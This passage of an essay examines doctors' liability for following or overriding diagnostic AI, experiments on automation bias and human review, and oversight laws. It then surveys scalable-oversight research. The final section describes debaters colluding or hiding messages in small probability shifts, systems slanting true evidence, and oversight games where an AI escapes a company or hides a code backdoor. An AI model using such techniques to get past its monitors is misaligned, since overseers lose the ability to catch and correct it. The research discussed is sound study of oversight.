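| **The doctor must not** | It lacks approval, or the patient falls outside its intended use | The answer conflicts with the other evidence, or a grave decision rests on it without any visible reason, and the doctor has not checked further |

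A doctor could justify not using a recommended system on the grounds that it was unavailable, that the patient refused, or that the patient was unlike those the developer designed it for, but general unease would not be enough. If the system is known to work less well for a group the patient belongs to, the doctor may also have to tell the patient.

Berz gives several reasons for caution. A system that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor. A system can also improve results overall while doing worse for people with rare conditions or for ethnic minorities. Some systems fail badly outside the conditions in which developers tested them. One study of models used in hospitals found that they missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries.

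When a body such as NICE endorses a system, individual doctors also have much less evaluation to do themselves. Few doctors have time to assess a system's training data, and it would be wasteful for thousands of them to try. NICE can examine the evidence once, and courts already treat its guidance as strong evidence of reasonable practice.

### The patients who lose

These conditions may have merit, but patients will be harmed if doctors ignore a better system until they are met. On Microsoft's emergency cases, the system made 33 more correct diagnoses per 100 than the doctors did. Even a tenth of that advantage in a real hospital would mean about 33 more correct diagnoses per 1,000 such patients. Without those diagnoses, some of these patients would die or lose the chance of treatment, and under Berz's rule many would have no claim because no institution had yet endorsed the system.

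Requiring doctors to understand each answer is especially harmful. REDMOD, the pancreatic cancer system, may never produce an explanation that makes clinical sense to a radiologist. Yet doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Berz replies that regulators hold drugs to clear standards of safety and effectiveness, and that the approval of AI systems does not yet offer the same assurance. This is a good argument for better trials, but it does not show that doctors should be free to disregard an opaque system that has passed them.

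Measurement can also partly address the concern that averages may mislead. Tests on old scans can show whether the system or a particular doctor was right more often, and how well the system does for patients of different ages and ethnic groups, if there are enough of them. The doctor has a solid reason to override the system if it does worse than that doctor or worse for the patient's group, but the general concern about averages is not much of a reason if the system does better.

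Berz's rule protects patients better when it requires further inquiry. A doctor does not need to be able to explain REDMOD's warning to order another scan. If a system has a good record on similar patients and a follow-up test is safe, reasonable care should require the doctor to investigate an unexplained warning, though not necessarily to accept it. This would preserve most of the benefit of an opaque system while reserving irreversible treatment for cases with more evidence.

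A warning's reliability also depends on how common the disease is. Berz gives an example from breast screening in which 1 per cent of women have cancer, the test detects 90 per cent of cancers, and 9 per cent of healthy women get a false alarm. Among 1,000 women, the test flags 9 of the 10 with cancer and about 89 of the 990 without it, so only about 9 per cent of the women it flags have cancer. A doctor who treated every flagged woman because the test was "90 per cent accurate" would harm many healthy women, but ignoring all the warnings would miss nine cancers.

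### One disagreement, four outcomes

Suppose a scan shows a shadow on a man's lung. The AI system reports cancer and recommends surgery. The doctor thinks it is an infection and would give antibiotics and repeat the scan in three months. A biopsy would be too dangerous because of where the shadow is. The doctor can follow the system or override it, and either choice may be wrong.

| | The system was right | The system was wrong |
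|---|---|---|
| **The doctor follows it** | Surgeons remove the cancer in time. There is no injury and no claim. | The man loses part of his lung for nothing. The doctor is probably liable if responsible doctors would all have waited, but has a good defence if guidelines endorsed the system for such scans and nothing contradicted its answer. |
| **The doctor overrides it** | The cancer spreads. The doctor probably has a defence if waiting was accepted practice, but is exposed if guidelines endorsed the system and the doctor had no good reason to depart from it. | The infection clears up. There is no injury and no claim. |

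The doctor may have been just as careless in the two outcomes that produce no claim. For example, a doctor who overrides a good system on a whim and happens to be right has not injured the patient.

In the other two outcomes, liability depends on accepted practice, which can give doctors poor incentives. Suppose 100 patients have shadows like this one, and the system is right about 80 of them. Doctors who always follow the system will send 20 patients for needless surgery, while doctors who always override it will leave 80 cancers untreated for three months. If accepted practice is to wait, those who follow the system could face 20 claims and those who override it none, although overriding it has probably done far more harm.

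If the profession comes to expect doctors to follow the system, the incentives reverse. Doctors who always override it face 80 claims, and those who always follow it face none. That is better for most patients, but a doctor with good evidence that a particular patient is one of the 20 has reason to keep quiet. Froomkin and colleagues worry about this effect. A rule protecting doctors who override for a specific, recorded reason would reduce it if courts judged the reason by what the doctor knew at the time.

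A patient whose doctor wrongly overrode the system also has an advantage in proving causation. The correct diagnosis is already in the file, whereas patients at a hospital that never bought a system have to show what it would have found. The man would still have to prove that earlier surgery would probably have made a difference.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

In the United States a jury often decides whether a doctor was negligent, so lay opinion matters as well as doctrine. In an early experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor whose treatment decision injured a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice.

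Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting advice to give the standard treatment than for rejecting it. But they did not judge doctors more favourably for rejecting advice to give an unusual treatment and giving the standard one instead. They generally thought it fairly reasonable for a doctor to follow either standard practice or the system. They were therefore more lenient than traditional doctrine towards a doctor who gave an unusual treatment on a system's advice.

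In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), 1,334 participants read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some participants read that an AI system had found the problem, others that the AI had missed it too, and others that the radiologist had not used AI. The table shows the percentage who sided with the patient.

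| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI system also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |

A radiologist who wrongly overrode the system fared worst. The liability figures for one who agreed with a system that was also wrong were only slightly lower than without AI, and the difference could have been chance. So the doctor who missed the tumour could not count on a jury's sympathy just because the system had missed it too.

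When Bernstein and colleagues told participants how often the system raised false alarms, support for the patient fell from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent in the brain-bleed case, but only from 78.7 to 73.1 per cent in the cancer case. The drop in the brain-bleed case makes sense, because ignoring a warning is less blameworthy if many such warnings are false. Knowing a system's false-alarm rate may therefore help a hospital's doctors defend themselves in court as well as treat patients.

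The results also suggest an unwelcome incentive for hospitals worried about lawsuits not to buy AI systems. A radiologist who misses a bleed is more likely to lose in court if an AI system caught it than if the hospital had no such system. Deleting the system's answers would be a poor alternative, because a court may hold missing records against the hospital. Real juries may behave differently from people reading a short story, since they hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case before they vote. Many claims also settle before any jury hears them.

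### Settling a disagreement before treatment

The case of the man with the shadow on his lung was unusually difficult because a biopsy was too dangerous. If it had been safe, the doctor could have ordered one instead of having to choose between trusting the system and overriding it. Either operating or sending the man away without a biopsy might then have been negligent, whichever diagnosis turned out to be right.

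When no test can settle a disagreement between the doctor and the system, Berz suggests that the hospital could ask a second doctor, particularly if the system reports low confidence or the stakes are high. The second doctor should ideally form an opinion before learning what the first doctor or the system concluded. A second opinion costs money and may not help much if the system outperforms every doctor at the hospital. Hospitals could also set up standing panels of doctors, data scientists, lawyers and ethicists. A panel would be too slow for an emergency, but it could study a series of disagreements and decide in advance whether to follow the doctor or the system in each kind of case.

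The doctor could also explain the disagreement to the patient. Patients cannot be expected to decide which expert is right, as Berz notes, but they can say which mistake they would rather risk. A man who sings for a living might accept a three-month wait to avoid losing part of a lung, while another might want the operation even though it could turn out to be unnecessary.

*Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) proposes treating the doctor and the system as a single diagnostic unit with joint responsibility. Doctors would have to justify on the system's screen both agreeing and disagreeing with it. This is sensible, because a doctor who has to explain only an override will find it easier to agree. But a court would still have to divide any damages among the doctor, the hospital and the developer.

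## What human review catches, and the laws that require it

A hospital that has a doctor approve every result from its scan-reading system relies on the doctor to catch some of the system's errors. Researchers have tested how well people do this in laboratories, hospitals and a software company. People often do better with a system's help than alone, but when the system is better than they are, their corrections tend to make its results worse.

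### How readily people follow a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an early demonstration in which researchers asked 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some of them, the robot went to the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway everyone had used to enter. The researchers expected people who had seen the robot fail to ignore it, but in the main experiment every volunteer followed it. Some people still followed it in a variation where it pointed to a dark room blocked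 by furniture.

In the team's earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people stopped trusting a robot that had made mistakes, so the students' behaviour in a smoky corridor may not predict how a radiologist behaves at a desk. But experienced doctors show the bias too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, covers a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The most experienced of them rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong.

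Training may not stop people from being misled by an AI's errors. NEJM Clinician reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers put serious errors into the advice that one group received, and that group scored significantly lower.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They switched to the system's side of a key threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure did not make them give up right answers more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

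### When people make a better system worse

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 doctors working in dermatology on multiple-choice questions. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, and only one doctor did worse with the system's help.

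That result is good for the system as an assistant but worse for the doctors as overseers. The study's counts imply that the system was right 644 times out of 736, or 87.5 per cent, so a doctor who accepted every answer would have been right more often than the doctors who used their judgment. The doctors gave the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the system was wrong, or 34 per cent, but they gave a wrong answer in 67 cases where the system was right. The system was fairly weak by current standards, and a better one would leave doctors fewer errors to catch and more right answers that they could wrongly override.

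When the doctors had been right at first, they were more likely to keep their answer if they thought that none of the sources supported the system's wrong one. They did so in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer. The samples are small, but the difference is large, and it casts doubt on whether doctors can supervise a system by reading its reasons.

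Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. They measured differences in standard deviations to combine studies that scored performance differently. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone where people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

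The table sets two tasks from one of those experiments beside the dermatology questions.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Answering dermatology questions | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can see when the AI has confused two species, but people who can't spot fake reviews themselves have little basis for deciding that the AI is wrong about one.

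Their experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most current systems existed, and many used students or paid online workers. But newer trials with doctors do not overturn the result. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that doctors with AI made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

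The meta-analysis also found that showing people an explanation or the system's level of confidence made no significant difference. This is a problem for Htin and Berz, whose proposals both rely on such aids. A later reanalysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, gives their proposals some support. It found that explanations were associated with better results when people also learned whether their answers had been right, and with worse results when they did not. The finding is tentative because few of the experiments gave any feedback. Radiologists also often get little feedback, because missed cancers tend to be found late.

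Some results favour human review more clearly. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths from 504 colonoscopy videos. They followed the system's advice more when it was right than when it was wrong, and doctors and system together outperformed either alone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists lost accuracy after seeing AI advice in only 32 of 5,264 readings, including 12 in which they adopted the system's mistake. The figure is low partly because the system was wrong only 120 times, so it is limited evidence of how pathologists handle errors.

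A hospital therefore cannot assume that requiring a doctor's approval makes a system that outperforms the doctor either safer or less safe. It has to compare the system's results with and without the doctor's changes. If the changes do harm, the hospital could divide the work differently, for example by letting the system decide the kinds of scan on which it is clearly better and giving the rest to doctors. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis tried a division fixed in advance. Their results were better than average, but three experiments are too few to be conclusive.

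### Attention, workload and lost skill

Most of these experiments were short, and the participants knew that researchers were studying them. Ordinary work is longer and duller. A doctor who approves 50 scans a day from a system that misreads one in 500 will encounter an error about once every ten working days, and less often as the system improves. Psychologists call the fading of attention during such work "vigilance decrement". Htin illustrates it with the crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in 2021. The device controlling engine thrust malfunctioned, and the pilots, who were used to it working, failed to check the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they could not recover.

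Review also becomes less thorough when there is more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI, which they had done by April 2026. The whole company was then producing 3.1 times as many proposed code changes as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled.

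| Share of code changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and to have approved the extra changes with little scrutiny.

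Yet the share of changes the company later had to reverse did not rise. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the human reviews may not have been catching many serious faults before. The damage may also not have surfaced yet, since He and colleagues point out that reversals miss security incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. A company in this position might reasonably decide that less human review is worth the saving, but it could not honestly tell its customers that a person checks every change.

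Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to check an AI's work. Four Polish clinics began using AI in late 2021 to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study of how well the clinics' doctors found adenomas without it. In the three months before the system arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent in 648 examinations done without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 examinations.

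The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so it does not prove that AI erodes skill, though many people took it as proof. The patients also differed somewhat between the periods. One expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) noted that the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been busier.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. The difference could be due to chance, but the results don't rule out a modest decline. Neither study followed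 doctors who had relied on AI for many years or trained with it from the start, so a hospital that depends on its doctors as a fallback should sometimes test them without AI.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires more of high-risk systems than an override button. According to Bauer, Article 14 obliges developers to design such systems so that their overseers can:

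- understand what the system can and cannot do
- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override that output
- stop the system.

Finding people with the competence, training and authority for this is the deployer's job under Article 26.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The original Act placed medical devices in this second group.

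A person who watches the screen but cannot understand or change the result does not satisfy Article 14 of the Act. The European Commission took the same view in draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, which say that a company cannot take a system out of that class by adding a reviewer who cannot in fact overturn its output.

The Act is less clear about how much ability it demands. None of the five items sets a minimum share of errors that oversight must catch. The better reading is that the oversight as a whole, including the hospital's own monitoring, must be able to find errors, even if no single doctor can. On a narrower reading, it would be enough if the doctor who approved the missed tumour understood the system's limits, knew about automation bias, read the report correctly, and had the power to reject it and switch the system off. But the power to override a system is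 useful only if the doctor can tell when to use it, so a regulator that accepted the narrower reading could approve a safeguard that catches no errors.

Manheim and Homewood use "control" for measures that prevent failures before or while a system operates, and "oversight" for detecting failures, usually afterwards, and for setting policy. The doctor's power to reject a report is control in this sense, although the Act calls it oversight. Checking later what happened to the patients whom the system cleared is oversight. This distinction helps explain why the hospital matters so much, since it may have very little control over an opaque system's individual answers and still have good oversight of its results.

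They also distinguish two reasons why reviewers miss errors. A reviewer who understands the work may slip, in which case another review can help. A reviewer who lacks the understanding to recognise the error will miss it again, and so will a colleague with the same training. For example, a second radiologist might well catch what a tired one overlooked, but adding more radiologists would not reveal the tissue patterns that REDMOD detects.

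### Verifying an ability

An inspector can easily check that a hospital has appointed an overseer, paid for a training course and put an override button on the screen. Bauer calls these measures a poor proxy for the ability to oversee AI, and cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for just under half of the errors they made with AI assistance.

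Bauer's own solution is a contract in which a company that sells human backup promises to pay a large sum whenever the client can prove that the backup failed. A company with no real backup could not afford this promise, so making it would be evidence that the company can provide the backup. The idea has some merit, but it depends on courts enforcing payments well above the client's actual loss, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the preservation of human skill as a reason to do so. It also works only for failures that somebody discovers.

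Measuring the ability is more direct. Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple score for cases where nothing better is available:

coverage × detection × remediation.

Coverage is the share of outputs that somebody checks, detection is the share of errors in those outputs that reviewers catch, and remediation is the share of caught errors that somebody then corrects. If doctors check every scan, notice 30 per cent of the errors and get 90 per cent of those corrected in time, the score is 1 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. If all errors are equally harmful, the review prevents 27 per cent of the harm from errors.

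For the software company, the score would have fallen by about a quarter when human coverage dropped from 89 to 68 per cent, even if the reviewers had reviewed just as well. If reviewers caught nothing when they approved without comment, the score would have fallen by nearly half.

Like the catch rate, the score ignores correct answers that reviewers change to wrong ones. The dermatology doctors would have scored 0.34, which sounds respectable, even though their changes introduced more errors than they removed. A regulator should ask how many errors reviewers fix and how many they introduce. The hospital can find both numbers by planting known errors among the reviewers' ordinary work, or by recording every override and following up the patients.

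### The driver who need not watch

In Britain, by contrast, a car counts as self-driving under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring the road in order to intervene. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", is not criminally liable for how it drives. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for that. A 2018 Act makes the insurer compensate anyone such a car injures while driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault.

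The person keeps some duties, such as making sure the car is insured and that children wear seat belts. The car may also signal them to take over. After a proper warning and enough time to respond, their immunity ends and they are responsible for the driving again. They need to be fit to drive and able to notice the warning, but they don't have to spot the car's mistakes. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

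The AI Act requires oversight by a capable person, whereas the British Act drops the requirement for constant watching and sets a higher standard for the machine. It requires safety principles under which authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car that is not good enough to drive unwatched cannot be authorised, and the person driving it still counts as its driver.

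A similar law for hospitals might let an approved system clear certain scans without a doctor's signature if a named company were responsible for its errors and an insurer compensated the patients harmed. That would be more honest than requiring a signature that adds nothing. It would suit only systems with strong results on those scans, and patients would need the insurance from the first day, because without it they would have no doctor to sue and no one else to claim from.

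The scheme also depends on the person realistically being able to do the task left to them. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on someone inside taking over in heavy rain. The plan fails if the owner starts using the car to send children to school alone.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest person, who often had little control over what happened, absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure. This protects the system and the company behind it.

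The usual example is the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit her as she pushed her bicycle across the road. The safety driver behind the wheel was streaming the television show *The Voice* on a phone. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber switched off the car maker's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and some months earlier it had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

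Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable. They charged the driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Htin sees the driver's phone use as an example of vigilance decrement, since people who passively monitor a reliable system look for something else to do. Htin concludes that the driver became a "liability sponge" for design failures.

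The driver deserves some of the blame, having been easily able to avoid watching a television show at the wheel. Federal investigators considered the driver's inattention the immediate cause of the crash, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their predictable loss of attention. Uber had cameras in the cars and could have checked the recordings. It was unfair for the blame to stop with the driver, because Uber designed the job and could foresee that some drivers would do it badly.

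### Negligence in a task people cannot do

Suppose the driver had put the phone away and watched the road, but reacted a second too late after two uneventful hours. Or suppose the doctor had studied the scan carefully, but it showed no visible sign of a tumour. The table compares these two cases with that of the actual driver.

| What the overseer did | Would a reasonable person have done better? | Who is likely to be at fault |
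|---|---|---|
| Streamed a show instead of watching the road | Yes | The driver, and also the company if it failed to supervise its drivers |
| Watched the road but reacted late after hours without incident | Perhaps early in the shift, but not reliably at the end | Mainly the company, if it relied on long shifts by one person |
| Studied a scan that showed no visible sign | No | Not the doctor, but possibly the hospital |

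The objective standard protects the doctor in the last row, since any reasonable doctor would have missed the tumour too. Htin's warning about laws that demand an impossible check is also less worrying for reviewers under the AI Act. The Act puts its duties on developers and deployers, so they are the ones who fail to comply if the check is impossible.

However, fault does not automatically pass from the reviewer to whoever designed the task. Employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence under vicarious liability, but this applies only when an employee was negligent. If the doctor did nothing wrong, the patient has to show that the hospital itself was careless. In *Wilsher*, Sir Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson suggested that a hospital could be liable in this way if it failed to provide sufficiently skilled doctors.

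The research on human review makes that easier to show. In 2016 a hospital might have said it had no reason to doubt that a careful doctor could catch a machine's errors. A hospital that says so now has to explain why it ignored a decade of experiments and never measured how often its own doctors caught errors. If a hospital told regulators or patients that doctors were checking the results, while its own records showed that they caught almost nothing, it is much like the landlord in *Alexander*, who knew the door had no handle.

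The hospital can still defend itself by arguing that no precaution worth its cost would have found the tumour.

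## Methods that help weaker overseers check stronger systems

Whether any affordable precaution could have found the missed tumour depends partly on research into scalable oversight, the study of methods that let weaker overseers reliably supervise stronger AI systems. Researchers have worked on it under that name since 2016. Much of their work is for developers, who need people to rate a model's answers during training even when those answers are too hard for them to judge. Some of the methods could also help a hospital or a software company decide whether to accept a finished answer. In most of the experiments a weaker AI model stands in for the human overseer, so the results may not hold for people.

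### Splitting a task into parts

In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification. An overseer who cannot answer a hard question breaks it into easier ones, has AI assistants answer those, and combines the results. Developers train a model to give the combined answer directly, and the improved model then helps with harder questions. The method assumes that the task divides into parts a weak overseer can judge, and that small mistakes in the parts don't add up to a large one.

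Someone reviewing a finished answer can split the work too. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for clashes. The organiser picks requirements at random, such as a speaker being free at a certain time, and checks them against fixed records. Even a very capable system cannot predict which requirements the organiser will pick, so it cannot hide its errors in the others.

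Random checking works better when errors are more common. Suppose the schedule has 10,000 requirements. If 100 of them fail, 300 random checks will find at least one failure about 95 per cent of the time, because the chance of missing every failure is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 per cent. If only one fails, the same 300 checks have a 3 per cent chance of finding it.

In some tasks a few random checks can expose even a single error. Suppose a system multiplies two large tables of numbers, A and B, and reports the answer C. A reviewer can pick a random list of zeros and ones, r, and check whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. This takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B, and a wrong C passes at most half the time. The chance that a wrong C passes five checks, each with a new random list, is at most (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent.

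More checks are not always better, because reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly fails 2 per cent of correct items and rejects the schedule at the first failure, a perfect schedule will pass 30 checks only 55 per cent of the time. People may also struggle to judge a part without seeing the whole. In a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

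A doctor can check an ordinary radiology report by splitting it into claims about which side of the body a lump is on, how large it is and how much it has grown since the last scan, but REDMOD's warning about the texture of a pancreas has no such parts to check.

### Critiques and debate

A second AI system can criticise the first one's answer. Once the critic points out a flaw, such as a security hole in a program, the overseer may be able to confirm it easily, even if they would not have found it themselves. In experiments published in 2022 and 2024, AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics also invented some flaws. In the 2022 experiments, larger models were better critics, but their answers were harder to criticise.

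In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and in theory they narrow their disagreement until the judge can settle it. For example, one system might say that a shadow on a lung is cancer and the other that it is an old scar. If they agree that the answer depends on whether the shadow was there two years ago, the doctor judging the debate can look at the earlier scan.

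The method assumes that the judge can decide that last point and that it is easier to win by telling the truth. A dishonest debater might win by making an argument so long and tangled that its opponent cannot show the judge the flaw. The two systems might also co-operate to deceive the judge.

In early tests, debate tended to help when the judge could not see a text that the debaters could quote, and it helped less when the judge could see everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied the harder situation, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed solution. A strong model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle and defended its answer. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The table compares this with a version in which the judge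 heard only the defence. The judge's score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

| Task | Strong model (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points, or +7.3 with simpler instructions |
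| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | No clear change |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | No clear change |

Debate could help even when the gap in ability was large, provided the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The gpt-oss judge checked less when it had a critic. Among its correct verdicts, it had tested the answer for itself 67 to 82 per cent of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31 per cent of the time with one.

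In the three successful pairings, the judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right ones about as often as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. An overseer might therefore get most of the value of a debate from a single critique, which takes less work.

All the judges were AI models, and every task had a known answer. Human judges could easily behave like the gpt-oss model. The dermatologists in the previous section often abandoned correct answers when a source seemed to support the system's wrong one. A hospital that wants to use a critic should first test whether the critic outperforms its doctors on old cases, and then whether the doctors check the critic's objections.

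A debate can also reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine an AI system that has to show a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the system could prove it in several ways. It picks true evidence that also hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage, though nobody asked it to establish the cause.

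Their mathematical model shows how such hints can build up. A debater reports a long series of probabilities, and a cross-examiner can challenge any that is too far from the truth. The debater shifts each report by a small amount, Δ, which is too little to justify a challenge and hardly changes its chance of winning. Over T rounds, the information it slips into the record grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T, until the record reveals the hidden message. Letting the cross-examiner challenge the average of many reports partly fixes this. Averaging over 100 rounds would reveal a steady shift about a tenth the size of the smallest shift detectable in a single round, but it gives the judge more to check.

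The model measures how much information the record contains, but a real judge might not notice the hint or be swayed by it. The model still shows why a hospital should check more than whether verdicts were right. A system could be correct about every tumour while choosing findings that make one company's treatment look necessary. Doctors would be more likely to notice this by comparing hundreds of its explanations than by studying one.

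### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

A developer can also train a strong model on answers from a weaker one. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues found that strong models trained this way often did better than the weaker models. Their explanation is that the strong model already has much of the relevant ability from earlier training, and the answers mainly show it which task to perform.

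This assumes that the teacher's mistakes have no strong pattern. Suppose a panel of doctors labels 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong through scattered mistakes. A capable model may still learn the correct rule if it is the simplest one that fits most of the labels. But if the doctors always miss the same kind of tumour, the rule that fits their labels includes that mistake, and a more capable model may reproduce it more closely.

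The method also gives an overseer no way to know whether the trained model's answers are right. The developer still has to test the model on cases with known answers, such as scans followed by a biopsy, and the hospital has to monitor the results.

### How success changes with the ability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight fares as the gap in ability widens. They had AI models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something, and described the gap using the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If two players' ratings differ by some number of points, the weaker player's expected score is

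1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)).

With no gap, this is 1/2. With a gap of 400 points, it is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 per cent. With a gap of 800 points, it is 1/(1 + 100), or about 1 per cent.

The formula applies to ratings in the game being played, and a player can be strong in general but poor at a particular game. Engels and colleagues therefore gave each model separate ratings for playing Guard and Houdini in each game. They then estimated how those ratings rise with general ability, which they measured using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The success rates below are for a gap of 400 points in general ability, so they can differ from 1/11.

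| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50 per cent of the time. The estimates also account for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages that each succeed 70 per cent of the time both succeed only 49 per cent of the time.

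The games show which tasks favour the overseer. In debate, judges improved with general ability, while debaters gained almost nothing from theirs. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than defenders did. Stronger attackers were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

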